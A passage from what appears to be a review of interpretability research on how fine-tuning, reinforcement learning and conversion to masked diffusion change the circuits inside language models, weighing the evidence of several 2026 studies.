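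The original model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6% of the model's heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and contained 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and contained 68%. The researchers conclude that SFT compresses a model's computation into fewer heads and disrupts more of the original circuit than RL does. This would help explain why RL does less harm to other test scores, as in the comparison by Huan and colleagues.

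A random choice of 265 of the 576 heads would contain, on average, 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 would contain 51%. The SFT circuit therefore shares hardly more heads with the original than a random one would. Either SFT replaced almost the whole circuit, or many different halves of the network can answer chemistry questions and the method doesn't reliably find the same one. Running the mask training twice on the untuned model would show which explanation is right. Each of the three circuits did as well as its whole model or better, which fits the idea that the network has many more heads than the task needs.

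The description of the experiment is also hard to follow. Rojas Nunez and colleagues say they started RL training from the SFT model, in which case RL must have brought back heads that SFT had removed. Yet they also describe both methods as starting with the whole original circuit and then diverging. In addition, the circuit is for chemistry questions, which are close to the training task, so we can learn little from it about the common sense or programming ability that tuning might have damaged. I'd trust the direction of the difference more than its size, but neither very much, since the result comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model.

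### Replaced circuits

The clearest case of replacement comes from converting an ordinary language model into a *masked diffusion model*. An ordinary model writes from left to right, whereas a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, and can use the words on both sides of a blank. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers train an ordinary model further instead. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with Llama 2 7B.

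A model can do two of the four tasks by reading from left to right. In one, it works out which of two people in a short story received something, and in the other, it names a year later than a given one. The other two tasks, combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown) and filling in a missing phrase, depend on the whole text. Each model's circuit consists of the 1,000 connections that EAP-IG ranked highest, using only questions that both models got right.

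The table converts the overlap scores into the approximate number of connections the two circuits share. Average depth is the layer a circuit is centred on, so a low number means the circuit is early in the network.

| Task | Models | Shared connections (of 1,000) | Average depth, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Qwen → Dream | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| Who received it | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
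| A later year | Qwen → Dream | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| A later year | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen → Dream | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen → Dream | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | Llama → DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On Countdown and the missing phrase, the circuits moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs of models. Kong and colleagues conclude that the retraining largely preserved the old pathways for the left-to-right tasks and reorganised them for the others. The shift in depth supports this well, but the shared connections are weaker evidence. Even on the left-to-right tasks, the models share at most 450 of 1,000 connections, and Dream kept more of Qwen's connections for the missing phrase than for the story.

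For Countdown, the old and new circuits give the same correct answers on the questions compared, and Dream solved twice as many problems as Qwen overall (47.7% against 23.6%). Performance therefore improved even though hardly any of the old circuit was left. DiffuLLaMA did somewhat worse on the story task than Llama 2 (87.6% against 97.2%), so there the conversion also reduced some ability. This conversion is far from ordinary fine-tuning because it changes the training objective, the data and which words the model can see, and the researchers don't try to separate these effects. The experiment shows that training can replace pretrained circuits when it requires a different way of working, but not that tuning a customer-service assistant would do the same.

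### Old maps

If developers know which circuit handles a task, they can tune only its components and freeze the rest, hoping to preserve the model's other abilities. This assumes that the components that matter before tuning will still matter afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps* by tracking circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B throughout SFT.

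They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the changes in every connection's effect on the output, where $I_{ij}$ is the effect of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$:

$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}}\right|.$$

The circuits changed a great deal, especially their attention parts. They changed even for a pronoun task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time, and in a test where it started at 100%, though circuits for tasks the model had mastered changed less than others. So a model can keep an ability and still come to use different components for it. This is a bigger change than in Prakash's result, where the old heads stayed and new ones joined them.

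Some of the measured change in circuits is probably noise. Hang Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found from two random samples of the same task at the same point in training. In one experiment, the correlation between them was 0.96 for the feed-forward parts and 0.78 for the attention parts. They take low agreement as a sign that the model doesn't yet have a stable way of doing the task. It could equally mean that attention circuits are harder to measure, which would make them appear to change more.

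A further experiment on arithmetic compared three ways of tuning: updating everything, updating only the 800 components that the circuit pointed to, and updating 800 random ones. Both restricted methods kept more accuracy on arithmetic and on a separate question-answering test than updating everything did. But the circuit's components did no better than the random ones, so the benefit came from changing less of the model, not from choosing which parts to change. Arithmetic accuracy never rose above its starting level with any method, so this is a weak test of what a model needs to change to learn. With a larger circuit, the chosen components did beat the random ones.

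They think other researchers have found such maps useful because of the kind of task involved. Feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, change less than attention heads, so an old map is still roughly right for removing dangerous knowledge of biology but not for a skill that depends on attention. In their own biology results, though, using the map raised the success of the removal only to 73.6%, from 71.6% with random components.

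When they used the circuit from a model they had already tuned as the map for tuning it again from the start, it worked much better than the old one. Of course, no developer who has already tuned the model needs the map. In a follow-up, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the new circuit instead. They tune the model briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which gives a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$. Then they estimate how the importance $E$ of each component would change if the weights kept moving in the same direction for $K$ times as far:

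$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Here $S$ is the rate at which a component's importance changes as the weights change. Because $K$ is not known in advance, the method averages over ten values of $K$.

Chen, Zhu and Wang report that this guides tuning better than existing maps in Mistral-7B, and that it scales to models of 13 and 30 billion parameters. Their argument for it is also a sound objection to much of the evidence on retention. Interpretability tools can only find a mechanism that the model already has. If the base model can't do a task at all, the components that look important for it before tuning may have little to do with the ones that do it afterward. Comparing those two circuits would show a large change even though the model had no ability to lose.

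### How much a matching circuit proves

All of these comparisons assume that different tasks have different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They defined circuits both as sets of heads and feed-forward blocks and as sets of individual neurons, and found them with EAP-IG and a second method.

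Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a typical example's circuit shared 88.6% of its components with the circuit for the whole task. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. Most of the components shared between tasks are feed-forward blocks, which every task seems to need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks.

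In circuits made of neurons, by contrast, disabling a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task about 29 points more than disabling another task's neurons, but only 3.9% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred across the task. Circuits can also be consistent without being necessary. For the logic task, the same heads and blocks kept appearing, but disabling them did little more harm than disabling random ones.

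The two methods also identified different components as important. Their circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method can therefore affect the circuit more than the choice of task.

Wang and colleagues find nearly the same components before and after tuning, but that may be because EAP-IG picks out the same general-purpose components for almost any task. For the same reason, finding a different circuit is weak evidence of damage. Li and Subramani compared components, not connections, so their 0.23 can't be compared directly with the low overlaps between ordinary and diffusion models, but it's a reason not to treat a low overlap as proof of replacement.

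This objection only partly applies to Prakash and colleagues, because they used only attention heads, at particular words in the prompt, and checked what information the heads carry. Their random circuits show that not just any 72 heads would work, but they didn't try 72 heads from a circuit for an unrelated task. If those also recovered much of Goat's score, the shared heads would show that tuning had kept some general machinery for reading a prompt rather than a circuit for keeping track of boxes.

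A tuned model's other abilities may depend most on that general machinery. When Li and Subramani disabled only the components that two tasks' circuits shared, accuracy fell more than when they disabled the rest, on every task except addition. Fine-tuning that disturbs a few of these shared components could therefore damage many abilities, including untested ones.
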